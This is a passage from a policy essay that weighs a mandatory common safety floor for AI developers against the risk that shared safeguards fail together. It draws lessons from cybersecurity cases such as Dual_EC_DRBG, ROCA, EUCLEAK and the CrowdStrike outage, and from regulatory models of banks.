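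For a better measurement, testers with permission to examine both safeguards could look for attacks that get past one and record how many also get past the other. Ghanem notes that inputs designed to fool one model can also fool related models, so results from ordinary questions could underestimate the problem. Testers would have to repeat the measurement as attackers changed their methods, because the correlation between failures depends on the mix of cases tested.

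Similarity between safeguards can also affect how hard attackers try. Suppose it costs €100,000 to find a flaw, and exploiting the flaw is worth €30,000 for each developer that has it. An attacker would lose money if only one developer had the flaw, but would profit if four did. A correlation measured while nobody is attacking can't capture this effect, because the shared design gives people a reason to attack.

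## What cybersecurity certification shows

Computer security has a much longer record of standards and certificates than AI safety, and its specialists have argued about monoculture for more than twenty years. Flaws have spread through products that had passed every required test, but there is also some evidence that a common minimum standard stops many ordinary attacks.

### The dispute over Microsoft

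In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the risks of Microsoft's dominance. Most computers ran Microsoft software, so one flaw could expose most of them to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him over the report. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the group may have undermined its independence by working with a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle. Those ties are a reason to check the report's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

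Part of the case against software monoculture was economic. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of running popular software. Attackers who target a common product reach more victims for the same effort, and a worm spreads faster because most of the machines it tries are vulnerable.

Schneier (2010), who had co-written the report, later objected in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires money and expertise, so one operating system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less expert staff. And two or three operating systems give little of the protection that hundreds of varieties give a potato crop.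 Bradner (2004) had similarly argued that if an organisation bought from ten vendors that shared no code, a flaw would expose about a tenth of its machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three vendors. Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

The fullest reply came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Schneier), computer scientists at Cornell University. The US Air Force planned to buy desktop computers with almost identical software, and in October 2007 Birman and Schneider held a workshop on whether this was safe. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks by what they exploit.

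| What the attack exploits | Identical machines | Diverse machines |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | Riskier, because somebody has probably set up at least one machine badly |
| An error in the software itself | Riskier, because every machine has the error | Safer, because only some machines have it |
| Misplaced trust between machines on a network | Safer, because there are fewer different ways in | Riskier, because any weak machine can open a way to the rest |

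The report recommended that the Air Force go ahead, because the experts believed setup mistakes were the most common weakness. They had no data on this, so the main premise of their advice was an informed guess. They also expected attackers to turn to software errors once the setup mistakes were gone, and they proposed artificial diversity as a defence. This uses a tool to make random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, could load parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack written for one copy would often fail on another. The defence works only some of the time, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help if the system has to keep running.

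In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that the usual warning about monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Uniformity may even help detect attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program could share the work of monitoring for attacks and alert each other when one detected an attack.

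The two sides disagree less than the argument over Microsoft suggested. Both accept that identical software shares its errors, and they disagree mostly about how much those errors matter compared with bad setup and the cost of variety. On standards, the Air Force report is closer to Geer. It describes any successful standard as a kind of monoculture, because attackers have good reason to study something that everyone uses. Artificial diversity doesn't help if the flaw is in the behavior the standard requires, because the random changes preserve that behavior.

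### A flaw in the standard: Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so software needs unpredictable random numbers. It usually produces them by expanding a short random seed with an algorithm called a random bit generator. NIST's guideline on these generators, SP 800-90, included four. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of others.

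Dual_EC uses two public constants, called P and Q. Kelsey (2015), who worked on the guideline at NIST, explains the problem in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. Whoever chooses the constants can do so in a way that gives them a secret shortcut for predicting the generator's output, or in a way that proves they know no shortcut. The published constants came without that proof. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a back door.

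The guideline allowed developers to generate their own constants. Its 2012 version (NIST 2012) required them to use a verifiably random procedure and to repeat an extra self-test whenever the software set up the generator. A developer worried about a back door could have done this extra work. But many customers, above all US government agencies, needed products validated under FIPS 140-2, the American standard for encryption modules. According to the clause quoted in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the listed constants "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2". The OpenSSL project, whose free encryption library is used in many products, asked an accredited test laboratory whether it had any choice and was told it had none. CERT/CC, which publishes security warnings, also noted that generating one's own constants was incompatible with the FIPS rules.

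So the guideline permitted the safer version, but that version could not be certified. This is the burden of justification at its most extreme, because no amount of extra proof would have been enough.

In 2014 NIST's advisory committee reviewed the affair with a panel of outside experts. According to the meeting notes in NIST (2014), the agency left the algorithm mostly unchanged because the Department of Defense already used the original version and because NIST thought a back door unlikely. Kelsey adds that the drafters wanted existing products to comply. Participants in the public review had spotted both the possible back door and a separate statistical bias during drafting, but the resulting changes didn't adequately fix either problem.

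The rule fixed the constants for those who chose Dual_EC, but it didn't make anyone choose it. DavidJohnston (2014), in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*, a reader's comment on a technology news site, correctly points out that any of the four generators was enough for validation. This limits the harm that can be attributed to the rule a good deal. NIST told the panel that more than 50 validated modules included Dual_EC, but warned that this didn't mean many products used it. The panel also noted that some versions of BSAFE, a commercial encryption library from the company RSA, used Dual_EC by default, so people who bought products built on those versions could have depended on it without choosing it.

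Choosing one's own constants does not guarantee safety either. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own value of Q instead of NIST's. In 2012 an intruder got into the company's code and replaced that value with another, which would have let whoever chose the new value read private traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

OpenSSL's experience with Dual_EC reveals more about the validation process than about the back door. OpenSSL included the generator because a sponsor had asked for everything in the guideline, and because validation took about a year, which made it sensible to include as much as possible. In late 2013 two researchers found a bug that stopped OpenSSL's version from working at all, so evidently nobody had ever used it. Yet the code had passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, because the bug didn't appear in the special mode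 that the tests required. Other companies had also validated rebranded copies of the same module, which probably had the bug too. The several hundred passes provided much less evidence than their number suggests, because each was close to the same test of the same code.

OpenSSL could not simply correct the mistake because, as LWN explains, changing even one line of a validated library cancels its validation. Metzger (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, had circulated a notice that the same rules kept OpenSSL from patching an earlier flaw "in the usual way". The process also discouraged new designs. OpenSSL's project manager considered a better way to write one of the module's internal checks, but stayed with the version that laboratories had accepted before. In his words, the validation programme "abhors novelty of any kind". He had an obvious grievance, but by his own account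 he kept a reference design for exactly the reasons that the second premise gives.

Once NIST decided to act, it could easily provide a partial remedy. In September 2013 it advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it then removed the generator from the guideline. According to NIST's history, it planned no transition period because users could switch to one of the other three generators. NIST (2015) reports that its programme for testing algorithms stopped testing Dual_EC in 2014. If the guideline had approved only one method, NIST would have faced a much harder choice between keeping a suspect generator and leaving users with no approved one.

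Harmonisation had meanwhile spread the problem to other standards. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) note in *Dual EC* that ANSI and ISO, the American and international standards bodies, had also adopted Dual_EC. A developer that consulted the NIST, ANSI and ISO standards would have found the same generator in each, and might have taken this for three independent opinions.

### A flaw in a certified component: ROCA and EUCLEAK

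With Dual_EC, the standard itself was suspect. In other cases the standard is sound, but many companies buy the same certified part, and that part is faulty. These are real counterparts to the earlier example of two AI developers buying one vendor's output filter. Two such cases involve Infineon, a German chipmaker.

The first, known as ROCA, concerned RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature that relies on pairs of large secret prime numbers. Infineon's software library used a shortcut to find primes quickly on small chips, but the shortcut produced only primes with a particular structure. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that they could use this structure to recognise a vulnerable key from its public half alone and then calculate the private half. They estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 per key for a common key length.

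The library was in products certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The Common Criteria certificates were at level EAL5+, near the top of a seven-level scale. The researchers found that the faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier and estimated that it was in at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports, login tokens and the security chips in laptops.

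Estonia had roughly 750,000 affected identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and reach public services online. In November 2017 the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them. The update moved the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the same chips also supported. As with Dual_EC, a second method was already available, so recovery was much quicker than it would have been if every card had needed replacing.

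In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's implementation of elliptic-curve signatures. One step of the calculation took slightly more or less time depending on a secret value. An attacker with physical access to the device could open it, measure its electromagnetic emissions and work out the private key. According to NinjaLab, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

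No public count of affected devices seems to exist. They include YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than version 5.7, and NinjaLab believed the flaw extended to all Infineon security chips that ran the same library. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in version 5.7, but owners can't update the firmware on older keys. The practical danger was small because an attacker would need the key and about €10,000 of equipment. NinjaLab said people were still safer using a vulnerable key than no key.

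Eighty evaluations failed to find the flaw partly because they weren't independent. Common Criteria lets the maker of a card or token build on the certificate of the chip inside it, so its evaluators don't have to repeat all the work on the chip. This saves a lot of money and is sensible if the original evaluation was good, but if that evaluation missed something, every certificate that relies on it has the same gap. Infineon also kept the design of its library confidential, so few outsiders could check it.

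It is harder to say how much certification influenced so many companies to buy from Infineon. Few manufacturers make secure chips, and Infineon would have been a large supplier under any rules. But EU law gives an electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one only if a certified device creates it. A government that wants such signatures can't choose an uncertified chip, so certification at least narrows an already small market.

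### A product bought to satisfy supervisors: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon that monitors companies' computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system so that it can monitor enough activity, but an error there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty file of detection settings. Falcon tried to read data that wasn't there, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

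Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That is close to the share the Storm worm infected, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike's customers were mainly large organisations that many people depended on. The percentage of machines affected, which Schneier had found reassuring, can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

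Patrick McKenzie, who writes about financial infrastructure, argued soon after the outage that banks had bought the product partly because of how they are supervised. American bank examiners work from handbooks that describe the security measures they expect, including protection for individual computers. A bank can satisfy an examiner more easily with a product the examiner has seen at other banks, and security software vendors know this.

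However, the handbooks describe a function and don't name a vendor, so banks could meet the same expectation with a competitor's product, such as Microsoft's. Airlines and hospitals, which bank examiners don't supervise, had also installed Falcon. They may have needed to satisfy their own auditors and insurers, or they may have thought it was a good product.

Both points can be true. A rule that names a function creates demand for products that perform it, and buyers then choose among them based on reputation, price and the wish to avoid an awkward conversation with an examiner. The evidence that this last factor affects the choice is thin. A better test would compare closely supervised banks with similar firms under lighter supervision, to see whether the banks were more likely to choose the market leader. Without that comparison, McKenzie's explanation is plausible, but it is unclear whether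 supervision affected which product banks chose or only whether they bought one.

CrowdStrike also complicates the lesson of OpenSSL, which couldn't fix a known bug without a new validation. CrowdStrike could change the software on millions of computers within minutes, and it sent the faulty file to all of them without trying it on a small group first. It has since promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

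### What a common baseline prevents: Cyber Essentials

Standards can spread improvements by the same route as flaws. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel that reviewed Dual_EC, gives two examples in his part of NIST (2014). NSA advice strengthened part of the Data Encryption Standard, an American encryption method from the 1970s, and later led to a better version of a widely used algorithm for checking that data is unaltered. Both times, everyone who followed the standard benefited, including people who could never have found the weakness themselves. Felten also thought the NSA had helped to shorten the Data Encryption Standard's keys, which made it weaker.

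The best-known attempt to measure the benefits of a common baseline concerns Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the British government launched in 2014. It asks organisations to have five kinds of protection:

- firewalls
- secure settings, such as changing default passwords
- prompt security updates
- limits on who can access what
- protection against malicious software.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. The scheme is voluntary, but suppliers need a certificate for some government contracts.

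Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls on networks modelled on those of four small companies, using about 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. The attacks worked without the controls, but the controls fully blocked about two thirds of them and at least partly blocked nearly all the rest.

Because the researchers compared the same networks with and without the controls, the result can't be due to careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate. But the controls were correctly installed, which isn't always true in a real office, and the attacks were the common kind the scheme was designed to stop. A skilled attacker with a new technique would probably do better.

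The most quoted figure is for Cyber Essentials, a cheap certification scheme. The government reports that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than those without. The controls may not account for the whole difference, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and the ones that do may well have been more careful already.

A made-up example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If 90% of certified companies and 20% of uncertified ones are careful, 1.9% of certified companies and 8.2% of uncertified ones will make a claim. Certified companies would then be 77% less likely to make a claim. Selection could therefore explain most of a very large difference.

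| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Share making a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Uncertified | 20% | 80% | 8.2% |

The insurance itself could add to the difference. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can get free cyber insurance with the certificate. Some may forget they have it and never claim, while a company that buys a policy may do so because it feels at risk.

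An official evaluation in 2024 found that 82% of certified organisations were confident the controls protected them against common attacks. This is weaker evidence than the tests or the claims, because people who have paid for a certificate have some reason to think well of it, and most can't see the attacks that failed.

Mandatory certification avoids part of the selection problem because careless businesses have to comply along with careful ones. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the more than 2,000 businesses that sell its services to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and it reported about 80% fewer security incidents. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

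Together, the figures are good evidence that the controls stop many routine attacks, though probably fewer than the 92% suggests. The Lancaster tests deserve the most weight because they show how the controls help and don't depend on who chose to take part.

Cyber Essentials also seems to achieve this without much of a monoculture. It requires things like a firewall and malware protection, but not particular products, so two certified companies can use all the same techniques without sharing a single product. But the danger hasn't really been tested, because only about 3% of British businesses in official surveys say they follow the scheme. If nearly all of them did, and most bought the same malware protection, they could have the same problem as CrowdStrike's customers.

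### How far the analogy carries over to AI

AI developers are in a much better position to patch flaws quickly than OpenSSL was. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can retrain a filter or block a new jailbreak for every user at once. None of the frameworks compared earlier certifies a fixed version of a filter and cancels the certificate if the developer changes it. A shared flaw in misuse safeguards could therefore be dangerous for days, whereas ROCA was dangerous for years.

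This advantage doesn't extend to models that anyone can download. Just as Yubico couldn't update its old keys, a developer can't recall copies of gpt-oss, so a flaw in the refusal training stays in every copy that people keep. Even for hosted models, quick updates help only after someone notices the problem, and EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years. Quick updates also carry the risk that CrowdStrike's did. If several developers rented a filter from the same vendor, one bad update could, within an hour, disable protection for all of them or block their legitimate users.

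The advantage could also disappear if regulators began to certify particular safeguards. A rule that required a new assessment after each change would push AI developers towards OpenSSL's position, where staying compliant can mean leaving a known flaw in place.

**Maturity of tests.** A cryptographic algorithm has a precise specification and one correct output for each input. These conditions are close to ideal for testing, yet a generator that couldn't run still passed hundreds of times. Nobody can write down the correct response to every dangerous request, so passing a test is weaker evidence for an AI filter than for an encryption module.

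Cryptographers also publish their algorithms, which let outsiders find the problem with P and Q. AI developers withhold most details of their classifiers to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. In this respect their filters are more like Infineon's library, and outsiders will have to find flaws by attacking the finished product. Weak tests are a reason for caution about design rules in particular, because a standard written now would fix a design before anyone knows how well it works. They are less of an objection to a baseline like Cyber Essentials, which consists of measures that are already well understood.

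The Air Force report's argument for expert configuration holds only if the experts who prepare one setup for everybody get it right. Irregular was an expert company too, but its mistake about internet access affected four developers.

**Number of vendors.** Bradner doubted that a buyer could find more than three operating systems. The EU Code has many more than three signatories, and the leading developers seem to build their own misuse filters, so AI safeguards currently have more makers than secure chips or desktop operating systems do. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five of them had equal numbers of users and completely separate designs, a flaw in one design would still expose a fifth of their combined users. Smaller developers are more likely to buy a filter than build one, and if they mostly bought from one or two vendors, that part of the market would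 be much more like the secure chip market in which Infineon sells.

One argument against diversity applies only partly to AI. In the Air Force's network, a single weak machine let an attacker reach the others because the machines trusted each other. Rival AI companies don't connect their systems in that way, so someone who gets past one company's filter gains no access to another's model. But an attacker who needs only one model to answer still has more places to try when designs vary.

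## Weighing a common floor against correlated failure

The fourth premise is that the added risk of joint failure can outweigh the gain from a higher floor. Most of the gains from a floor don't require developers to use the same design. Joint failure also matters far more for some harms than for others, so a common design can make the public safer from one danger and less safe from another.

### The case for a common floor

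A common floor lifts the weakest developers, who are far behind the leaders. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the US grading scale, where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No other company scored above 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last with 0.33. On risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, the three leaders each got a C+ and four companies got an F.

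The gap may be growing. Cumming (2025), announcing the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, wrote in a headline that the top performers were pulling further ahead. Since then, xAI and DeepSeek have both dropped from a D to an F, although OpenAI also slipped slightly and Meta improved.

These grades are expert opinions about how companies behave and what they disclose, not failure rates. The four companies that ignored the institute's survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) may have lost marks for not responding. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, also told a news agency that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Its complaint about the grading is fair, but a company can't run filters on copies it no longer controls, so part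 of the gap in protection is real.

Mistral signed the EU Code and still came last, which is awkward for supporters of a floor. However, the panel used evidence from before 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could fine anyone, so the grades are weak evidence of what an enforced floor would do.

A floor also stops competitors from cutting safety to save money. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

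An example with two invented developers, A and B, illustrates the incentive. Each is considering a safeguard that costs €5 million. Every safeguard installed makes a scandal less likely, which is worth €4 million to each company, since a scandal at one also hurts the other. But a developer that installs the safeguard alone launches later and loses €10 million of business to its competitor.

| Gain in € million | B installs it | B skips it |
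|---|---|---|
| A installs it | A +3, B +3 | A −11, B +14 |
| A skips it | A +14, B −11 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B each earn more by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although they could each have gained €3 million. A rule that binds both solves the problem. It only has to require a level of protection, because A and B could install different safeguards at about the same cost and still be €3 million better off.

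A common floor can also make developers' claims comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. If one developer says its filter stops 95% of attacks and another says 99%, but each used its own private test, a customer cannot tell which filter is better. A common test would help, and it need not favour any design if testers are free to improvise.

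The last benefit is that developers can share repairs. If five developers run the same filter, one repair works for all of them. With five different filters, the developers can still learn what to test for from a report of a new jailbreak, but each must check its own filter and design its own repair.

Only this last benefit depends much on a common design. The others need a common level of protection or a common test, and Cyber Essentials suggests that a floor can stop many routine attacks without requiring specific products. Another serious argument for a common design is that the best engineers might build something better than most developers could build alone. The five-developer example below assumes this is true.

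### A floor in the wrong place

A floor doesn't always raise safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a creator that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The creator goes first and brings the model to a safety level β<sub>0</sub>. The specialist then raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. In the simplest version of the model, their payoffs are:

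Creator: δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

Revenue is r per unit of final safety, and the creator gets a share δ of it. Each company's cost is a coefficient, c<sub>0</sub> or c<sub>1</sub>, times the square of the work it does, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

To see how a rule can backfire, let r be 2, let the two companies split revenue equally, and set both costs to 1. Each company then earns 1 for every unit of safety it adds and pays the square of the amount it adds, so it maximizes profit by adding 0.5 units. Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 1.

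Now a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.8, which the product already exceeded. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even if it starts from nothing. If the creator does no safety work, it earns 0.80 instead of 0.75. So it stops, the specialist does all the safety work, and the product ends up less safe than before.

| Who must meet a floor | Creator's safety work | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
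|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist, at 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Creator, at 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Creator at 1, specialist at 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With suitable floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule makes that possible.

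The strictness of a standard matters as well as its placement. In this example, safety would also double if the regulator required only the specialist to reach 2. The creator would do just enough work to keep the specialist in business and would take all the profit.

In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while floors on both the creator and the specialists avoided this. They also show that a floor can backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as the creator would have done some safety work voluntarily and the specialist would have made a profit.

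The model generously assumes that safety is a number everyone can measure, that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers wouldn't pay for protection against a rare disaster, the creator might have done little voluntary safety work anyway, so a weak rule would have little to displace.

This model represents safety only as a level, so it can't be used to determine whether products fail together. It supports a well-placed floor, but not a common design. It does suggest that a floor on the creator of an AI model would reduce variety only slightly, because it would improve a component that the specialists adapting that AI model already share.

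### Five developers and three kinds of harm

In an example with invented numbers, five developers use different safeguards, each with a 0.10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. A regulator could have them all switch to a better design with only a 0.04 chance of failing, but if that design failed, it would fail at all five developers at once.

For each developer, the switch is clearly an improvement because its own safeguard becomes less than half as likely to fail. Whether the public benefits depends on how failures lead to harm.

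If one failure is enough to cause the harm, the independent designs prevent it only when all five hold. The chance of that is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59, so the risk is 0.41. The common design cuts the risk to 0.04.

If the harm happens only when all five fail, the risk with independent designs is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00001. The common design raises it to 0.04, which is 4,000 times as high.

Harm might also grow faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square, five failures do 25 times as much harm as one. Expected harm, in multiples of the harm from one failure, is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average. This is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 for the independent designs. For the common design, expected harm is 0.04 × 25 = 1.00.

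The table also includes the case where harm is proportional to the number of failures. The last column gives the failure rate that the common design would have to stay below.

| How harm arises | Five independent designs | One common design | Common design wins if it fails less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Harm is proportional to the number of failures | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
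| Harm grows with the square of the number | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.028 |
| All five must fail | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.00001 |

The common design is 60% less likely to fail than the designs it replaces. This makes it the better option for the harms in the top two rows, but not for those in the bottom two. If harm grows as a power of the number of failures, the two options are equally good when the exponent is about 1.7. If harm instead requires a minimum number of failures, the common design is better when that minimum is two (a 0.04 probability of harm against 0.08) and worse when it is three (0.04 against 0.009).

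Full independence is unrealistic, as Eckhardt and Lee's model shows. If the five designs had the uneven failure rates used to illustrate that model, the chance that all five fail would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, and the expected squared harm would be 0.86 instead of 0.70. The common design would still do worse on both measures, but by a smaller margin.

The example also changes two things at once, since the common design is both better and shared. Suppose the floor instead lowered each of the five designs' failure probability to 0.04 but left them independent. The chance that all five fail would be about one in ten million, and the expected squared harm would fall to 0.23, far below that of the common design. But the chance of at least one failure would be 0.18, compared with 0.04 for the common design, because each of the five safeguards could fail separately. Sharing a design therefore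 lowers the risk when one failure is enough to cause the harm, even if the shared design is no better than the separate ones.

### Misuse through the weakest model

A person who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model gives it, so a single model's failure is enough. The gap between the strongest and weakest safeguards therefore matters more than their average strength.

Suppose four developers each have a 0.05 chance of failure and the fifth has a 0.30 chance. The average is still 0.10, and the chance that at least one fails is 0.43. If a floor brings the worst developer down to 0.10, that chance falls to 0.27. This helps more than having the other four cut their own failure rates to 0.01, which would lower it only to 0.33.

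But a floor helps only with the developers it binds. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some developers to release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They also expect some countries to stay permissive even if others make safeguards mandatory. And where people can download a model, a small team can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

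If a sixth developer outside the rules had a 0.5 chance of failure, moving the other five to the common design would cut the overall risk from 0.70 to 0.52, a much smaller gain than before. If the sixth had no safeguards, the floor would give no protection against someone who knew about that developer, provided its model was capable enough for what they wanted to do.

The case for a floor against misuse is strongest while the regulated models can do dangerous things that others can't. This lead is unlikely to last for any particular capability. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and another company's claim two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They recommend that society also prepare for models without safeguards, for example by making its computer systems harder to attack. A floor can give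 society more time to prepare.

### Losing every fallback

Some harms occur only when no alternative is available. A hospital might contract with several AI suppliers so that it can switch if one shuts down. But if all of them use the same safeguard, and a serious flaw forces them to shut it down along with the models it protects, the hospital has no supplier to switch to.

Individual users can also lose their fallbacks. A toxicologist whose legitimate question trips one company's filter can ask another company's model, unless every company uses the same filter. Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure sameness with the same kind of ratio as the coincident-failure ratio for filters. The ratio is 1 for the five independent designs and 0.04 divided by 0.04<sup>5</sup>, or about 390,000, for the common design.

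The measure is designed to separate the tendency to fail the same people from the general level of accuracy. It is therefore useful for detecting a monoculture, but it can't show whether the monoculture is worth having, because the ratio would be just as high in the misuse case, where the common design is ten times safer.

A second model may answer a request that the first refuses, which helps the hospital and the toxicologist but also the weapon-maker. Asking whether diversity among models is good in general therefore can't settle the argument about it.

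A regulator who cares about both problems has to compare their severity. In the five-developer example, the common design lowers the chance of a successful misuse by 0.37 and raises the chance of losing all five models by 0.04. If these were the only two harms, the common design would be better unless losing all five models were more than about nine times as bad as one successful misuse.

For biological weapons, that seems like a high bar, since a single success could kill a great many people. For fraud or ordinary hacking, it is easier to imagine that losing every major AI service at once would be nine times worse. The answer could also change as hospitals and power companies depend more on AI.

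### Simultaneous outages and the regulator's dilemma

Outages are an obvious example of harm that grows faster than the number of failures. If one AI service goes down, its customers can switch to competitors and specialists can help with repairs, but if five go down together, there is no spare capacity and everybody needs the same specialists. The CrowdStrike crash did enormous damage in this way. Still, the five-developer example only guesses that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, and a slightly lower exponent would reverse the result.

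Economists had this argument about banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied banks that can spread their money over several kinds of asset. Doing so lowers a bank's own chance of failure, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets and tend to fail at the same time. The model assumes that the damage grows disproportionately with the number of banks that fail. The regulator must therefore choose between letting each bank make itself as stable as possible and requiring banks to differ to protect the system.

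A hypothetical case with two banks and two assets shows how the dilemma arises. Each year, each asset independently has an 8% chance of a moderate crash and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank that puts everything in one asset fails if that asset crashes at all. A bank that splits its money equally between the two survives one moderate crash but fails if either asset crashes severely or both crash moderately.

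| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 0.18 | 0 |
| Chance that both banks fail | 0.01 | 0.046 |

Each bank can more than halve its own risk by splitting its money, so both do. But this makes a double failure 4.6 times as likely. The regulator would prefer the banks to differ if a double failure did more than five times as much damage as a single one. Below that point, what is best for each bank is also best for the system.

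AI developers face a similar problem to banks when they stack safeguards. Several layers are probably safer than one, but if every developer builds the same stack, each becomes safer and also more like the others. Unlike banks, though, developers don't have to choose from a fixed list of options, and two classifiers built separately differ more than two holdings of the same bond.

Beale and colleagues describe banks that become alike on their own initiative. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, shows that a capital requirement can also make banks alike, even though it doesn't tell them what to hold. In the terms used for AI frameworks, the requirement is an outcome rule. It limits how much a bank can stand to lose in a very bad year relative to its own funds.

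Without the rule, a bold bank and a cautious bank hold different portfolios. If a safer project has an average return of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and a riskier one has 2% for both, then by Zhou's formulas a bold bank might put 20% of its money in the safer project and 80% in the riskier one, while a more cautious bank chooses 64% and 36%. The two banks' returns then have a correlation of about 0.82.

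Once the limit is tight enough to constrain both banks, each chooses the mix with the highest return for the risk it is allowed to take. That mix is two parts of the safer asset to one part of the riskier one, with the rest in cash, and it is the same for both banks however bold they are. Each bank takes less risk, but their returns have a correlation of exactly 1.

Zhou then finds that the rule can raise or lower total risk to the system when extreme losses are more common than in the usual bell curve. Zhou gives a condition under which the rule always lowers total risk, but a regulator could check it only by examining the balance sheets of every bank together.

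This matters for the first premise because it means that a framework with no design rules could still make safeguards alike. Most of the EU Code's rules on misuse leave the design open in this way. However, Zhou's banks choose from the same two projects and agree on the returns, whereas AI developers can invent new safeguards and disagree about how well the existing ones work. Developers should therefore be under less pressure to choose the same safeguards, at least until somebody publishes a reliable ranking of safeguards by cost and effect.

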